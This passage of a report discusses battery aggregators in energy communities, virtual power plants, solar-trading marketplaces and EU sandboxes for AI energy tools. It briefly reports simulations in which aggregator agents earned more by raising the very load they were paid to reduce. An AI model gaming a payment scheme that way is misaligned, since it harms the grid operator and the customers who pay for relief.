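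The law also prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which could matter if one aggregator controlled most of a street's batteries. A court would first have to accept that the street is a separate market, which is doubtful while every home can buy from an ordinary supplier. The practical safeguards against price rises without an agreement are rules the designer writes into the scheme, such as a price ceiling or a fixed key.

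### Services that could bring strategic agents back

Home batteries give agents more to decide, because a battery owner under a dynamic key can choose when to draw on the shared power. An organiser could make that choice for hundreds of owners at once. According to Oesterreichs Energie, the capacity of batteries connected to solar panels in Austria rose from 481 MWh in 2022 to 2,202 MWh in 2024.

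Companies and research institutes are building services for this, though most of the news so far consists of announcements. In September 2026, the Californian utility PG&E announced a virtual power plant with partners that include Google and Tesla. According to Rewiring America (2026), another partner, the project aims to enrol more than 20,000 devices already in customers' homes and will use batteries, smart devices and heat pumps to reduce peak demand. Such a service has no auction between neighbours. The operator would be the strategic player if the utility paid it to relieve the grid. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, aggregators in that position earned more by adding to the load they were paid to relieve.

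Marketplaces are also returning. *A new digital marketplace facilitates the trading of surplus solar energy* (Chulilla, November 2026) reports that the NEXUSFLEX project has developed and assessed a marketplace model that uses optimisation algorithms from IREC, a Catalan energy research institute. In India, Ten News' *Digital energy leap* covers the launch of the trading app PowerXchange. Outlook Business' *Govt to Roll Out India Energy Stack After Pilot Launches* reports plans to test the digital system behind the pilot in five states before a national rollout.

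The European Commission encourages tests of AI-based tools in energy communities under regulatory sandboxes, which relax some rules for a limited trial. In 2027, it plans to examine how local energy markets could connect to the wholesale market. If they do connect, agents that now only follow an allocation key could have prices to bid on, and more of their trades could come under REMIT.
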